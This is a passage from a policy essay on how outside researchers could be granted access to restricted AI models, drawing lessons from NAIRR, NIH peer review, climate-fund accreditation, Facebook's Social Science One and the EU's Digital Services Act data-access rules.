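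Researchers can begin with a start-up project to test their code and prepare a full proposal. According to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, larger requests had no fixed upper limit, but applicants had to justify the amount by the project's nature, scientific importance and computing needs. If a good project needed more than was available, NAIRR could grant part of the request or move the project to another resource. All users had to work at American institutions in the United States.

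These are sensible ways to deal with scarcity, and an access board could copy the start-up projects. A researcher might show that her method works on an ordinary model before she gets a version without safeguards. Moving researchers between resources is harder with AI models. A biologist can often run her analysis on a different supercomputer, but someone studying why Claude misbehaves can't switch to a competitor's model.

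Harrington and Vermeulen reported that Anthropic excluded research on Claude from its donation. This matters because a panel could judge every proposal fairly and still have no way to approve such a study.

Anthropic does give free credits for research on its models through its own programme, and *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* says they are for AI safety and alignment work that the company considers high priority. Anthropic therefore supported research on Claude when it chose the topics, but excluded it when a public funder handled the applications. There may be an innocent reason, such as wanting its own safety staff to judge those proposals, and the NAIRR condition may have changed since 2024. But a review board should insist that donors can't exclude research on their own products.

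Donors can also run part of the selection, as Microsoft did with its own call for proposals for cloud computing credits under the pilot, which has now closed. NAIRR also offers nothing like a model with its safeguards off. Its credits pay for usage, and Anthropic's own programme rules out nonpublic models and exemptions from its usage policy. NAIRR therefore shows that a public body can share out donated AI credits, but it hasn't had to decide who can be trusted with something dangerous.

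### When politicians overrule the panel

For decades, scientists controlled most of the NIH's choices. The agency usually had only a few political appointees, and staff scientists and outside experts had a key role in choosing the directors of its 27 institutes and centres (Undark, *At NIH, a Power Struggle Over Institute Directorships Deepens*, 2026). The grant review panels' scores were advisory, but the institutes normally followed them.

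That changed in August 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that made peer review advisory and told senior officials not to "routinely defer" to it. Political appointees could also cancel grants that didn't fit their agency's priorities. A week later, the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, told the institutes not to rely on merit rankings when deciding what to fund, according to Truthout's *Political Appointees Given Greater Power to Fund or Block NIH Research*.

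Jennifer Troyer, who oversaw grants at one of the NIH's institutes until she resigned at the end of 2025, said some awards she had signed were stopped because the health department, the White House or its budget office had flagged them as unacceptable. She called this extra stage a "black hole" in an NPR report that WXXI News carried as *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). In the 2025 fiscal year, the NIH committed its money about 44 days later than in 2021 to 2024, and it was still 42 days behind in early July 2026. The extra review may not explain the whole delay, but applicants waited longer and were less certain of the outcome.

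In May 2026, the budget office and 41 other agencies and departments proposed making political review a general rule for federal grants. Senior appointees would check awards before agencies issued them, and discretionary awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable. Agencies could also end a grant whenever they decided that doing so was in their interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported that the proposal drew almost half a million responses.

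In September, Congress passed a stopgap funding law that prevents the budget office from finalising the rule through 11 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). Later that month, the White House considered going further at the NIH by creating a committee to approve its grants. The members would reportedly have included Bhattacharya and the budget director, Russell Vought, according to Mogensen's *What a Trump order to put political appointees in charge of NIH*. The White House dropped the plan after senators from both parties objected, Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026) reported, but it could return in another form.

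Senators have discussed writing lasting protection for merit-based grants into a spending bill, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on 3 December that the budget office had asked Congress to extend the stopgap funding to 31 March with its existing exceptions. If Congress lets the block on the grant rule lapse, the administration can finalise the rule.

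The administration has a reasonable argument for part of this. Taxpayers pay for the grants, and elected governments have always influenced which diseases get money. An NIH spokesperson told KFF Health News that peer review would remain the cornerstone of funding decisions, with less weight on the exact rankings. Since rankings near the funding line predict so little, following them strictly is hard to defend scientifically. But unreliable rankings are also a reason to settle close cases by lottery, so that nobody chooses the winners. Letting an appointee choose gives that person more room to reward friends and punish critics.

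The same could happen to a board that grants access to AI models, especially a public one. The NIH's panels kept their members, criteria and conflict-of-interest rules, yet officials later in the process could still stop an award. A minister who had to countersign the board's decisions could block them in the same way, however good its reviewers were. A safer law would let officials set broad priorities and security requirements in advance, but would require them to give a reason that an independent body could check if they rejected an individual researcher.

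### Where grant panels are a poor guide

Grant panels have more time than an access board would. An NIH application usually takes most of a year from submission to award, while Mythos 5 lasted twelve weeks. An access board could sort proposals early, as grant panels do, to reject the clearly weak ones quickly, but it wouldn't have time for a full meeting on every application.

Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham, argues in a draft paper, *The Republic of Science Grants*, that the NIH has a strong record of choosing promising projects but is weak at enforcing its rules after approval. It leaves much of this enforcement to scientists and their universities, which is one reason scientists accept its authority. He would keep scientists in charge of choosing projects but give oversight to a tougher agency where mistakes could be dire or serious errors are hard to spot.

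That division would suit AI access. An academic who can recognise a good virology experiment may not know how to detect a stolen password, and may be reluctant to report a colleague who breaks the rules. A bad decision about access can also give a dangerous model to someone who would misuse it, whereas a bad grant mostly wastes money. The review board could therefore judge the research, but someone else should monitor the accounts and have the power to cut off an account the same day.

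## Could accredited institutions hand out access, as environmental funds do with money?

A panel that reads every proposal needs many reviewers and a lot of time, whether it ranks the good ones or draws lots among them. A developer could instead check an institution once and let it decide which of its own researchers get access. The virologist's university already knows who she is and how she runs her laboratory. The developer would also deal with a few hundred institutions instead of thousands of individuals.

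### Delegated approval

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed letting accredited institutions hand out access, as a remedy for the account suspensions that researchers faced when they tested public models in good faith. A company could also sue these researchers for breaking its terms of service.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue researchers who followed its published rules for testing models and reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it wouldn't suspend their accounts for the same work.

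An AI developer could let universities, public bodies or non-profits authorise researchers, so that connections at the company would matter less. Each organisation would get its own API keys, which are codes that identify the account making each request. The developer could then trace every request to an organisation, which would be responsible for any misuse of its keys.

Longpre and colleagues also sketched a way to handle accounts that look suspicious. Researchers would register their plans in advance, giving their names, proof of affiliation, a timetable and the forbidden topics they meant to ask about. Suppose the virologist registers a study of a public model, and her questions about growing viruses set off an alarm:

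1. The company looks for her registration. If there isn't one, it can suspend her account.
2. If there is one, the company checks that she belongs to a recognised institution, that her questions fit the plan and that she hasn't broken the rules on reporting flaws.
3. If she passes and the company is still worried, it can suspend her, but it then contacts her supervisor or institution and explains why.
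4. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and gets an answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The company can also ask her head of department whether the university stands by the work.

Longpre and colleagues thought this would probably rule out the vast majority of malicious users. That seems right for impostors, who would struggle to get a head of department to vouch for them, but requiring someone to vouch wouldn't stop a genuine member of the department with bad intentions. Longpre and colleagues give no data on how common either group is, and they say the risk of misuse needs more study.

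Registration also has a drawback for critics. The virologist would have to tell the company in advance what she planned to test, and the company could fix that one weakness before she measured it. The university could avoid this by keeping the form and showing it to the company only after an alarm. The company would then see requests from the university without knowing which researcher sent them, which would help someone whose last paper had embarrassed the company.

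The legal promise is broader, covering independent researchers as well as professors, because it depends on what researchers do rather than where they work. Longpre and colleagues insisted that the company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith, since it could then withdraw the promise from anyone it disliked. In the United States, they worried mainly about a computer crime law that allows lawsuits over unauthorised access and a copyright rule against breaking digital locks.

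Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the two promises. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still unclear. Delegation has had less success, and in the verification programmes of 2026 the companies still approve applicants themselves, sometimes with the government.

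### From public models to restricted ones

Longpre and colleagues were writing about models that anyone could already use, so a university's approval would only have kept a researcher's account open. With a restricted model, the university would be giving its researchers access they couldn't get anywhere else.

Protection from suspension also doesn't stop a model from refusing. The virologist could register her test and keep her account, but the model would still refuse to coach an amateur through growing a virus. To allow the test, the developer would have to connect the university's keys to a version with fewer safeguards, which would require much more confidence in the university.

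OpenAI's special access programme for life science partly follows this model because it approves whole institutions, but OpenAI decides which ones to consider. Longpre and colleagues warned that delegation would be severely limited if companies chose only a few partners or left out critical ones. They suggested that the NAIRR pilot help choose the institutions, and they wanted the list to include foreign universities and non-profits such as EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models.

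### Accrediting people who examine models

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) suggested accreditation or vetting for a narrower purpose, to decide which outside examiners are qualified to test a model. Governments would require developers to give those examiners enough access to do so. An examiner might have to show expertise, independence and an ability to keep dangerous information from leaking.

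Anderljung and colleagues argued that whoever controls access can block an examination. A developer can also influence the result by choosing and paying the examiners, limiting their questions or stopping them from publishing. Accreditation removes only some of this influence, because a developer that can hire any of 20 accredited examiners can still pick the friendliest. They pointed to Enron, the American energy company whose auditors failed to report years of fraud, partly because they weren't independent of its managers. Anderljung and colleagues suggested having several teams examine the same model and paying more to teams that found flaws.

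The 2026 plans for private verification organisations and certified auditors likewise cover only people who check models. None of these proposals explains in much detail who would win accreditation, how long it would take or what would happen if the accreditor changed its mind. They also don't draw on environmental funds, which have faced all three problems. These funds, too, have something scarce to give out, and they rely on other organisations to find good uses for it and prevent harm. The comparison isn't exact, because copies of an AI system can be dangerous in a way that money isn't.

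### How the Green Climate Fund works

The Green Climate Fund, established in 2010, is the largest fund for projects that help developing countries cut emissions and cope with climate change. It works through other institutions, which it accredits after checking whether they can manage money and prevent their projects from harming people or the environment. According to the fund's *Entity accreditation*, public, private and non-governmental bodies can apply, whether local, national or international.

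The Fund's board has 24 seats, 12 for developed countries and 12 for developing ones. Two observers from civil society and two from business can speak at its meetings but can't vote.

An accredited institution designs a project and submits it to the Fund. The government of the country concerned has to confirm that it doesn't object. The Fund's staff and an independent panel of technical experts then assess the proposal, and the board decides whether to approve it. If the board approves, the institution manages the project and is accountable to the Fund for how it is carried out.

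An independent complaints office, the redress mechanism, hears from people who say a project has harmed or could harm them. A developing country can also ask the office to reconsider a proposal that the board has rejected. AI developers offer no similar recourse to researchers they turn down.

An accredited institution can propose and run projects, but the fund's board still approves each one. Longpre and colleagues would give universities more power, because a university could authorise its own researchers without asking anyone.

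The Fund's original rules also limited what each institution could propose. One might be accredited only for projects of up to $10 million with little environmental risk, while another could run large and risky ones. Similar limits would suit AI access well. The virologist's university might be accredited to approve vaccine research on the developer's machines, but not to approve tests without biology safeguards or to keep model weights on its own servers. It could apply for broader accreditation once it had a good record.

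### Who gets accredited first?

Accreditation by the Green Climate Fund has been slow. Fiji Global News' *GCF unveils game changing reforms to accelerate climate funding access* reported that it took 30 months on average, and that the Fund's reforms aimed to cut this to nine. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 after twelve weeks. If new versions kept coming at that rate, a university would miss about eleven while waiting 30 months for accreditation, or about three while waiting nine. But the university would wait only once, while a review board could delay every project.

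Simplifying an approval process doesn't always make it faster. In 2017 the Fund introduced a simplified procedure for some projects, but its own evaluators found that it had done little to reduce paperwork or time, according to Devex's *Why the Green Climate Fund's simplified approvals aren't that simple*. Several organisations that had received money through the procedure also said it was neither fast nor simple.

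In 2020 the Green Climate Fund's Independent Evaluation Unit found that large international bodies accounted for 86 per cent of the Fund's project portfolio. National and regional bodies, known as direct access entities, accounted for the other 14 per cent. That split is six years old and doesn't prove that the Fund was unfair to smaller applicants. Recipient countries choose which type of institution to work with, according to the Unit's brief on accreditation, and some may have preferred a development bank or United Nations agency with more experience.

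But national bodies also complained about the Fund's requirements. In Devex's *Developing nations welcome potential changes to GCF accreditation process*, Zerihun Getu, an Ethiopian finance official, said they "do not reflect institutional and operational realities in least-developed countries". The manager of the climate finance unit at a Senegalese body, the first African institution to register with the Fund, said the process took a lot of time and effort. Applying is easier for an organisation that already has lawyers, auditors and written policies, because a small one may have to create the policies first.

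Ten years after the Fund's creation, the evaluators also urged the board to re-examine the purpose of accreditation. Four years later, their *IEU Synthesis on Access in the GCF* (2024) began, "Access has become somewhat inscrutable."

Universities would probably have the same experience with AI. One with a large security team and a biosafety office could apply in the first month. The virologist's mid-sized university might have to hire people first, and it might not bother if only three of its researchers wanted a restricted model. Even if her work were better than anything at the larger university, she would have to wait while its researchers gained the kind of lead that early grant winners get.

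The Green Climate Fund pays for help with preparing applications, and lets organisations without accreditation carry out projects under an accredited one. An AI scheme could copy both. The second would be quicker for the virologist, who could get access through a larger university nearby. But that university would then be deciding which of its competitors' researchers get access, so she would need somewhere else to appeal.

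### An older fund with fewer partners

The Global Environment Facility, which began in 1991, pays for work on biodiversity, pollution and climate change. At first it worked through only the World Bank and two United Nations agencies. It gradually added others and had 18 by the mid-2010s, including large conservation charities and a few national bodies, such as Brazil's biodiversity fund. Starting with three partners let it begin quickly, but most organisations that wanted to manage projects had to go through one of them.

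Its council has 32 members, 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from formerly communist countries. If they can't agree, a decision needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries and of countries that gave 60 per cent of the money. The largest donors can therefore block a decision together, but they need other countries' support to pass one.

An AI accreditor could require separate majorities among the developers and the independent members on its board. Developers would probably find this easier to accept than losing control, but they could use their veto to keep out a university that had criticised them. It would be safer to give them a veto over security standards and leave the decision on each institution to the whole board.

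### When outsiders choose the recipients

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) delegated more than either fund. In 2022 Congress provided $2.8 billion for grants to reduce pollution and climate risks in disadvantaged communities, and the EPA let outside grantmakers choose the recipients of some of that money.

According to the US District Court for the District of Maryland's opinion in *Green & Healthy Home Initiatives, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the EPA explained that applying for federal grants took a long time and kept small organisations out. Each grantmaker would work with the EPA to design a simpler process, then choose local projects itself. The EPA announced the 11 grantmakers in December 2023, according to NADO's *Environmental justice grants*.

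Three of them, covering 15 states and 315 tribes, received $60 million each. Of each award, $48 million was for community projects and $12 million, or 20 per cent, was for setting up the process, finding and helping applicants, and administration. Universities that approved AI access would have similar costs. If a developer gave them free usage but no money for staff, they would have to pay for the checks themselves.

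#### The grants stop

All three grantmakers had made their first selections by February 2025, when the new administration terminated their initial grants and suspended the rest, which it terminated in May. The letters said that the grants no longer matched the agency's priorities and listed possible problems such as fraud and waste, using the same text for each grantmaker. The court concluded that the administration terminated the grants only because its policy had changed, so a grantmaker couldn't have saved its grant by doing a better job.

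In June 2025 the US District Court for the District of Maryland ruled that the terminations were unlawful and set them aside for the three organisations that had sued. The grantmakers had argued that their agreements didn't let the EPA end a grant just because its priorities had changed. The court rejected that argument, but held that Congress had ordered the agency to fund this kind of work and that it couldn't ignore the order just because it disliked the policy. The EPA appealed, and in May 2026 Schooner, Livshiz and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Professor Steven L. Schooner in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees*, were still urging the appeals court to uphold the ruling.

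Other recipients had mixed results in court. In January 2026, the same appeals court threw out an order restoring money to another group of cities and non-profits, because it thought the dispute belonged in a court that handles claims for money against the government (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Climate Grants Were Legally Canceled, Appeals Court Says*, 2026). In July, an appeals court in Washington revived another lawsuit that a judge had dismissed (Mehta, *DC Circ. Revives Challenge To EPA's $3B Grant Cut*, 2026).

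A judge in South Carolina ruled in June 2026 that the EPA had acted illegally when it ended the whole $2.8 billion programme. But he didn't order the agency to restart it, partly because the staff who ran it had already been fired (Inside Climate News, *Judge says EPA illegally cancelled a $2.8 billion environmental justice program*, 2026). An order to revive the programme followed on 22 July. The appeals court halted that order a month later (Clark, *Appeals court sides with EPA on climate grant pause*, 2026). The halt was still in place when the programme reached its end date of 30 September (Jones, *Environmental Justice Grants Face Legal Test*, 2026).

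#### The larger green bank case

The EPA also tried to cancel a separate $20 billion programme that eight organisations were to use for clean energy loans. It said it was worried about self-dealing, conflicts of interest, unqualified recipients and deliberately weak oversight (EPA press release, 2025). A divided appeals court ruled for the recipients in August 2026. Six of its ten judges said that cancelling the grants over a policy disagreement alone probably broke the law (The Spokesman-Review, *Trump's EPA was wrong to terminate billions in climate grants*, 2026).

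The administration has asked the Supreme Court to step in. The case involves $16 billion, and the EPA calls it the largest grant cancellation case ever (Phillis, 2026, *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions*). As of 3 December, the Court hadn't decided whether to hear the case, and the money remained frozen (Johansson, 2026, *EPA climate grants*). One recipient says its share was already in its bank account.

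#### What this means for universities

An AI accreditor should expect accusations like the EPA's, whatever the courts decide about those. A university could approve its own professors too easily, or give access to a friendly laboratory elsewhere. It would need a conflict-of-interest rule and records that an outsider could audit.

Universities would also need protection from a developer or government that changed its mind. The three grantmakers were backed by an act of Congress and still spent the rest of 2025 and much of 2026 in court. A university with access to a restricted model would probably have only a contract written by the developer, and the developer could revoke the university's access in seconds. A university that spent a year building a secure facility would therefore be taking a large risk.

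The contract could reduce this risk by requiring, say, six months' notice before a developer ended access for any reason other than security. The developer could still suspend access immediately in an emergency, but would have to justify this to the accreditor within a few days. These terms would not protect access from a government order like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June.

### What could AI access borrow?

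| Feature of the environmental funds | Possible version for AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal seats for developed and developing countries | Equal seats for developers and research institutions | Good for writing standards, but can't make a developer supply a model |
| Observers who can speak but not vote | Civil society groups and small companies attend meetings | Good, except when members discuss secret security evidence |
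| Accreditation limited by project size and risk | Separate accreditation for each kind of access | Very good |
| Local institutions find and manage projects | Universities approve and supervise their own researchers | Good for people who have an institution |
| Independent technical panel | Outside experts check the riskiest requests | Good if there are few such requests |
| Complaints office | Appeals for refused researchers, and a place to report harm | Good for appeals, weaker for harm that nobody can trace |
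| Institutions answer for their projects | Universities answer for misuse | Poor if misuse could be catastrophic |

Shared seats would stop developers from writing the standards alone. Otherwise they could demand security that only their existing partners had, or define research in a way that excluded their critics. But some of the seats for research institutions should go to universities without accreditation, because accredited universities would benefit from keeping others out.

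Contributors can also leave. In early 2025 the United States cancelled $4 billion that it had promised to the Green Climate Fund, and the other board members couldn't make it pay. An AI developer that disliked the accreditor's decisions could similarly withhold its next model unless a law required it to take part.

The best reason to involve universities is probably their local knowledge. A developer can see what the virologist types but not what happens in her laboratory. Her university knows whether she has had safety violations, whether she really has a grant for vaccine research, and when a student with access leaves. It can also inspect her laboratory. But a small university may know much less about AI, and an independent researcher has nobody to vouch for her. A non-profit could sponsor such researchers, which Longpre and colleagues' list of partners would allow.

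A panel of outside experts, like the Green Climate Fund's technical panel, could check a university's judgement without repeating all its work. The university could approve the virologist's vaccine project on its own, but it would have to send her test without biology safeguards to the panel. If one in ten of 600 applications needed this second check, with three reviewers each, the panel would write 180 reviews, compared with 1,800 if a full review board examined every application. The accreditor would have to define which projects count as risky, since a university in a hurry might describe a dangerous project as routine.

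### Can a university answer for misuse?

Longpre and colleagues would make each organisation responsible for misuse of its keys, but they don't say what the penalty would be. An environmental fund can stop the next payment or ask for money back. If someone at a university used a model to make a dangerous virus, the university couldn't take the knowledge back and might not be able to pay for the damage.

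The simplest penalty is to switch off the university's keys, but this would punish many innocent people. Suppose each authorised researcher has a one in 1,000 chance of seriously misusing a model in a given year, independently of the others. With n researchers, the chance of at least one case is

P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

That is 2 per cent for a university with 20 researchers and 18 per cent for one with 200. If one case ended everyone's access, the larger university would lose it about every five or six years, even if its checks were as good as the smaller one's. In practice, a developer might be more reluctant to cut off 199 other people at a famous university than 19 at an obscure one.

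A harsh penalty also makes universities less honest, because a department that finds a problem knows that reporting it could stop all its colleagues' work. A university that expects blame for misuse but little credit for good research might refuse the virologist as readily as a nervous company would.

Even when an outside body has the power to act, enforcement can take years, which would be far too long for a misused AI model. In 2021 the Green Climate Fund's complaints office received a complaint that a forest project in Nicaragua could expose Indigenous and Afro-descendant communities to more violence. A regional development bank was the accredited institution in charge. The Fund ended the project in 2024, after concluding that it didn't comply with the Fund's rules.

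Giving each researcher her own key under the university's account would solve part of this. The developer could cut off one researcher within minutes without affecting the others. It would also keep watching for misuse, because it can see patterns across several universities that no single university could see. Each key could carry a number instead of a name, and the university would reveal the name only if there was an alarm.

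The university would then be responsible for what it controls, such as checking who gets a key, training them and cancelling the key when they leave. It would lose its accreditation if it skipped those checks or hid a problem, but not simply because one researcher had deceived it. To tell these cases apart, the accreditor would need the right to inspect the university's records and enough staff to do so before something went wrong.

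## What happened when outsiders chose researchers for company data?

A university that approves its own researchers still depends on the developer to supply the model. Social scientists depended on Facebook in a similar way after it agreed in 2018 to let outsiders decide who could study its data. The outsiders chose the researchers within months, but Facebook took much longer to deliver the data.

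### Social Science One

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had data on tens of millions of Facebook users, which an academic had collected through a personality quiz. The scandal gave Facebook reason to be more open about its effect on elections, but also to be wary of academics.

Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, wanted full access to Facebook's data and the freedom to publish whatever he found. Facebook wouldn't give both to the same people, so King and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, split access and publishing freedom between two groups in a project they named Social Science One. A commission of senior academics could see confidential information about what data the company had, but its members gave up the right to publish research based on it. Other academics would get specific datasets and could publish without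 Facebook's approval.

The commission would decide which questions to study, with input from Facebook. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American non-profit, would hire peer reviewers to choose the projects. King said the commission's role would stop Facebook from "only choosing the ones where they'll look good", according to Social Science Space (2018). Facebook put in no money; seven charitable foundations with varied politics paid for the project, and an eighth joined later.

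The first call for proposals, in July 2018, offered a dataset of web links that people had shared on Facebook. The SSRC received nearly 100 proposals from more than 150 researchers by January. The *Social Data Initiative Update* (2019) reported that the SSRC's reviews took two months on average, instead of the usual four to six. The SSRC had also added an ethics stage, in which reviewers considered how a project might harm Facebook's users or how others might misuse its results. Applicants from universities without an ethics board could get help and money to have their plans checked.

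In April 2019 the project announced 12 winning teams. Schrage and Nayak (2019) wrote for Facebook in *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media's Impact on Democracy* that the teams included more than 60 researchers from 30 institutions in 11 countries, and that the company had played no part in choosing them. The SSRC also said its reviewers had worked without input from Facebook. Liang and colleagues later proposed a similar arrangement for AI models, but theirs would let the company overrule the reviewers, which Facebook couldn't do.

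### Late data, with half the Americans missing

The winners couldn't yet start the research they had proposed. On the day of the announcement they got access to two existing tools, one for following public posts and one for looking up political advertisements. Facebook was still working out how to release the links dataset without exposing its users.

Schrage and Nayak described several safeguards. Facebook would remove identifying details, make researchers work through a secure portal and limit how many questions they could put to the data. It was also testing differential privacy, which adds random noise to the figures. In its standard form, one person's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε:

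P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

When ε is small, nobody can tell from the results whether a particular person clicked on a link, but a smaller ε requires more noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 50. A link that 10,000 people shared will usually appear to have between 9,900 and 10,100 shares. A link that 30 people in one age group shared might appear to have 120 shares, or minus 40. Researchers can still study popular stories, but they lose much of the detail about small groups.

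Facebook had good reasons to be careful. Cambridge Analytica had got its data from an academic, and in July 2019 American regulators fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy. But the foundations were paying for research that couldn't begin. In August 2019 they gave Facebook until the end of September to deliver the data, and when it missed the deadline they began to withdraw. The SSRC stopped running the reviews, as it confirms in *Are you still accepting applications for Social Media and Democracy Research Grants?* That December, the project's co-chairs and European advisers complained publicly that academics still didn't have adequate access.

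Facebook released the dataset, which covered 38 million links, in February 2020, 19 months after the first call. In September 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that the dataset's figures didn't match a report Facebook had just published about its most viewed posts. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose activity gave no clear sign of their politics. It apologised and blamed a technical error. By then, some researchers had spent a year and a half on data that overrepresented politically engaged Americans.

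The SSRC's reviewers couldn't have prevented this, because they judged proposals and never saw the data. Giglietto found the error only because Facebook had published a second set of figures that he could compare with the first.

### Independence by permission

Facebook's next large project with academics, a study of the 2020 American election, gave them much richer data but less independence in choosing the team. King and Persily recommended two professors to the company, Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who then recruited the rest. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, 17 academics took part and agreed with the company at the start to publish whatever they found. They worked alongside researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company. To protect users, only Meta's staff handled the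 raw data.

The team could run experiments that no outsider could have run alone. In one, thousands of volunteers saw posts in chronological order for three months, while others kept Meta's algorithmic feed. The first four papers came out in July 2023. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from the New York University centre that Tucker helps run, reported that the algorithms strongly affected what people saw, but changing them did not sway the volunteers' political attitudes.

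Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as fully independent and noted that the company hadn't paid them. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who observed the project from the inside, partly disagreed in a commentary in *Science*, which he discussed with Tech Policy Press. He judged the studies trustworthy and rigorous but didn't think other companies and academics should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". The researchers could report what they found, but Meta decided whether the study happened and what data they could see.

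Wagner thought Meta's interests might have affected the order of the work. *Does social media polarize voters?*, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, reports that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. Even if every paper was accurate, the first headlines would suit the company.

Meta also controlled the platform during the experiments. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported in *Science* that Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to show people less misinformation, and that the paper on the chronological feed hadn't accounted for this. So the comparison group didn't see Facebook's ordinary feed for part of the experiment. The paper's measurements of their attitudes may still be right, but they are weaker evidence of how Facebook affects people in normal times.

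Seger and colleagues applied Wagner's phrase to AI because a developer has the same power over researchers, and probably more. Anyone can see public Facebook posts, and users can share their own data with researchers. But people without approved access can see what a restricted model writes only if a user shares it. If the developer changed the model's filters halfway through a study, the researcher might notice only that her results had become strange.

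### A legal right to data

Platforms cut back voluntary access in the following years. Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in 2024, and X began charging high prices for its data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that platforms also want to stop AI companies from training on their data without permission, which resembles AI developers' worry about distillation.

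Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children. Each company handles requests for public data itself, but under Article 40(4), a national regulator chooses which researchers get data that the public can't see. Article 40(4) took effect in October 2025, after the European Commission adopted detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025).

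Applicants can live outside the EU, but they must meet seven conditions to become "vetted researchers". Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces these conditions from the law. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must be able to keep the data secure, and must show that they need the data they request for the length of time they request it. Their project must be about systemic risks in the EU or how well a platform reduces them, and they must promise to publish the results free of charge.

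The process then works like this:

1. The researcher applies through a Commission website, either to the regulator in her own country or to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base.
2. If she applies at home, that regulator gives a first opinion, but the platform's regulator makes the decision. For most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
3. The deciding regulator has 80 working days to check the seven conditions, though it can take longer if it explains why. It may ask outside experts for advice, as long as they have no ties to the researcher or the platform.
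4. If she passes, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request", which sets out the data, the deadline and how the platform must provide access. It also publishes a summary.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on only two grounds. It can say that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. Either way, it has to propose an alternative.
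6. The regulator decides within 15 days. A platform that still objects can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator can decline, and its decision stands if mediation fails. Either side can also go to court.
7. The regulator can later end the researcher's access if she stops meeting the conditions, after giving her a chance to respond.

Some of these rules would have helped the researchers who worked with Facebook. Platforms can't automatically refuse data for commercial reasons, though those reasons can justify stricter security. They must hand over the documentation that explains the data, including records of changes, and can't add their own conditions on how researchers store or analyse it.

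The process is slow even under its own rules. Eighty working days is 16 weeks, longer than Mythos 5 lasted. A dispute that used all the time allowed for changes and mediation would add about 17 weeks.

### No approvals in the first ten months

Regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official confirmed that nobody had obtained any data yet (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Regulators still hadn't approved any applications in mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

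Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) gave a conflicting account the same month in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They wrote that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI summaries, though they may have meant only that it had applied for access. If Weller's count is right, no platform had yet received a request that it could dispute, so the rules on changes and mediation were still untested.

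*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) gives the best description of a rejection. Their team at two Dutch universities wanted TikTok data on hidden political advertising by influencers during Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of them had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work, and the team applied on the day the website opened. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator replied that they had failed five of the seven conditions.

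The researchers failed to prove that they worked at their universities because their documents weren't in English or Irish, the only languages accepted by Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. The regulator also wanted more information about their commercial independence, security, choice of data and publication plans. Their security plans followed standards that had been good enough for successful grant applications.

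Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for applying before the regulators had published much guidance. They conclude that Article 40 is a legal procedure and researchers who treat it like a grant application will fail. An applicant needs her university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the beginning. Small institutions had the same problem with the Green Climate Fund.

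Critics also object that researchers must apply separately to each platform, even to study one problem across several. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller found these superficial, so applicants still have to guess what exists. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that because the law never defines "data", companies can reduce it to ready-made, anonymous statistics.

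Companies have been less consistent than the regulators, at least with public data. The Commission found that X accepted 4.7 per cent of researchers' requests, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. TikTok approved about three quarters of its applications, according to Bruns's website, Snurblog. X had little reason to call its data too sensitive for researchers. Anyone could buy equivalent access for $5,000 a month, according to Marsh and Seiling (2026) in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

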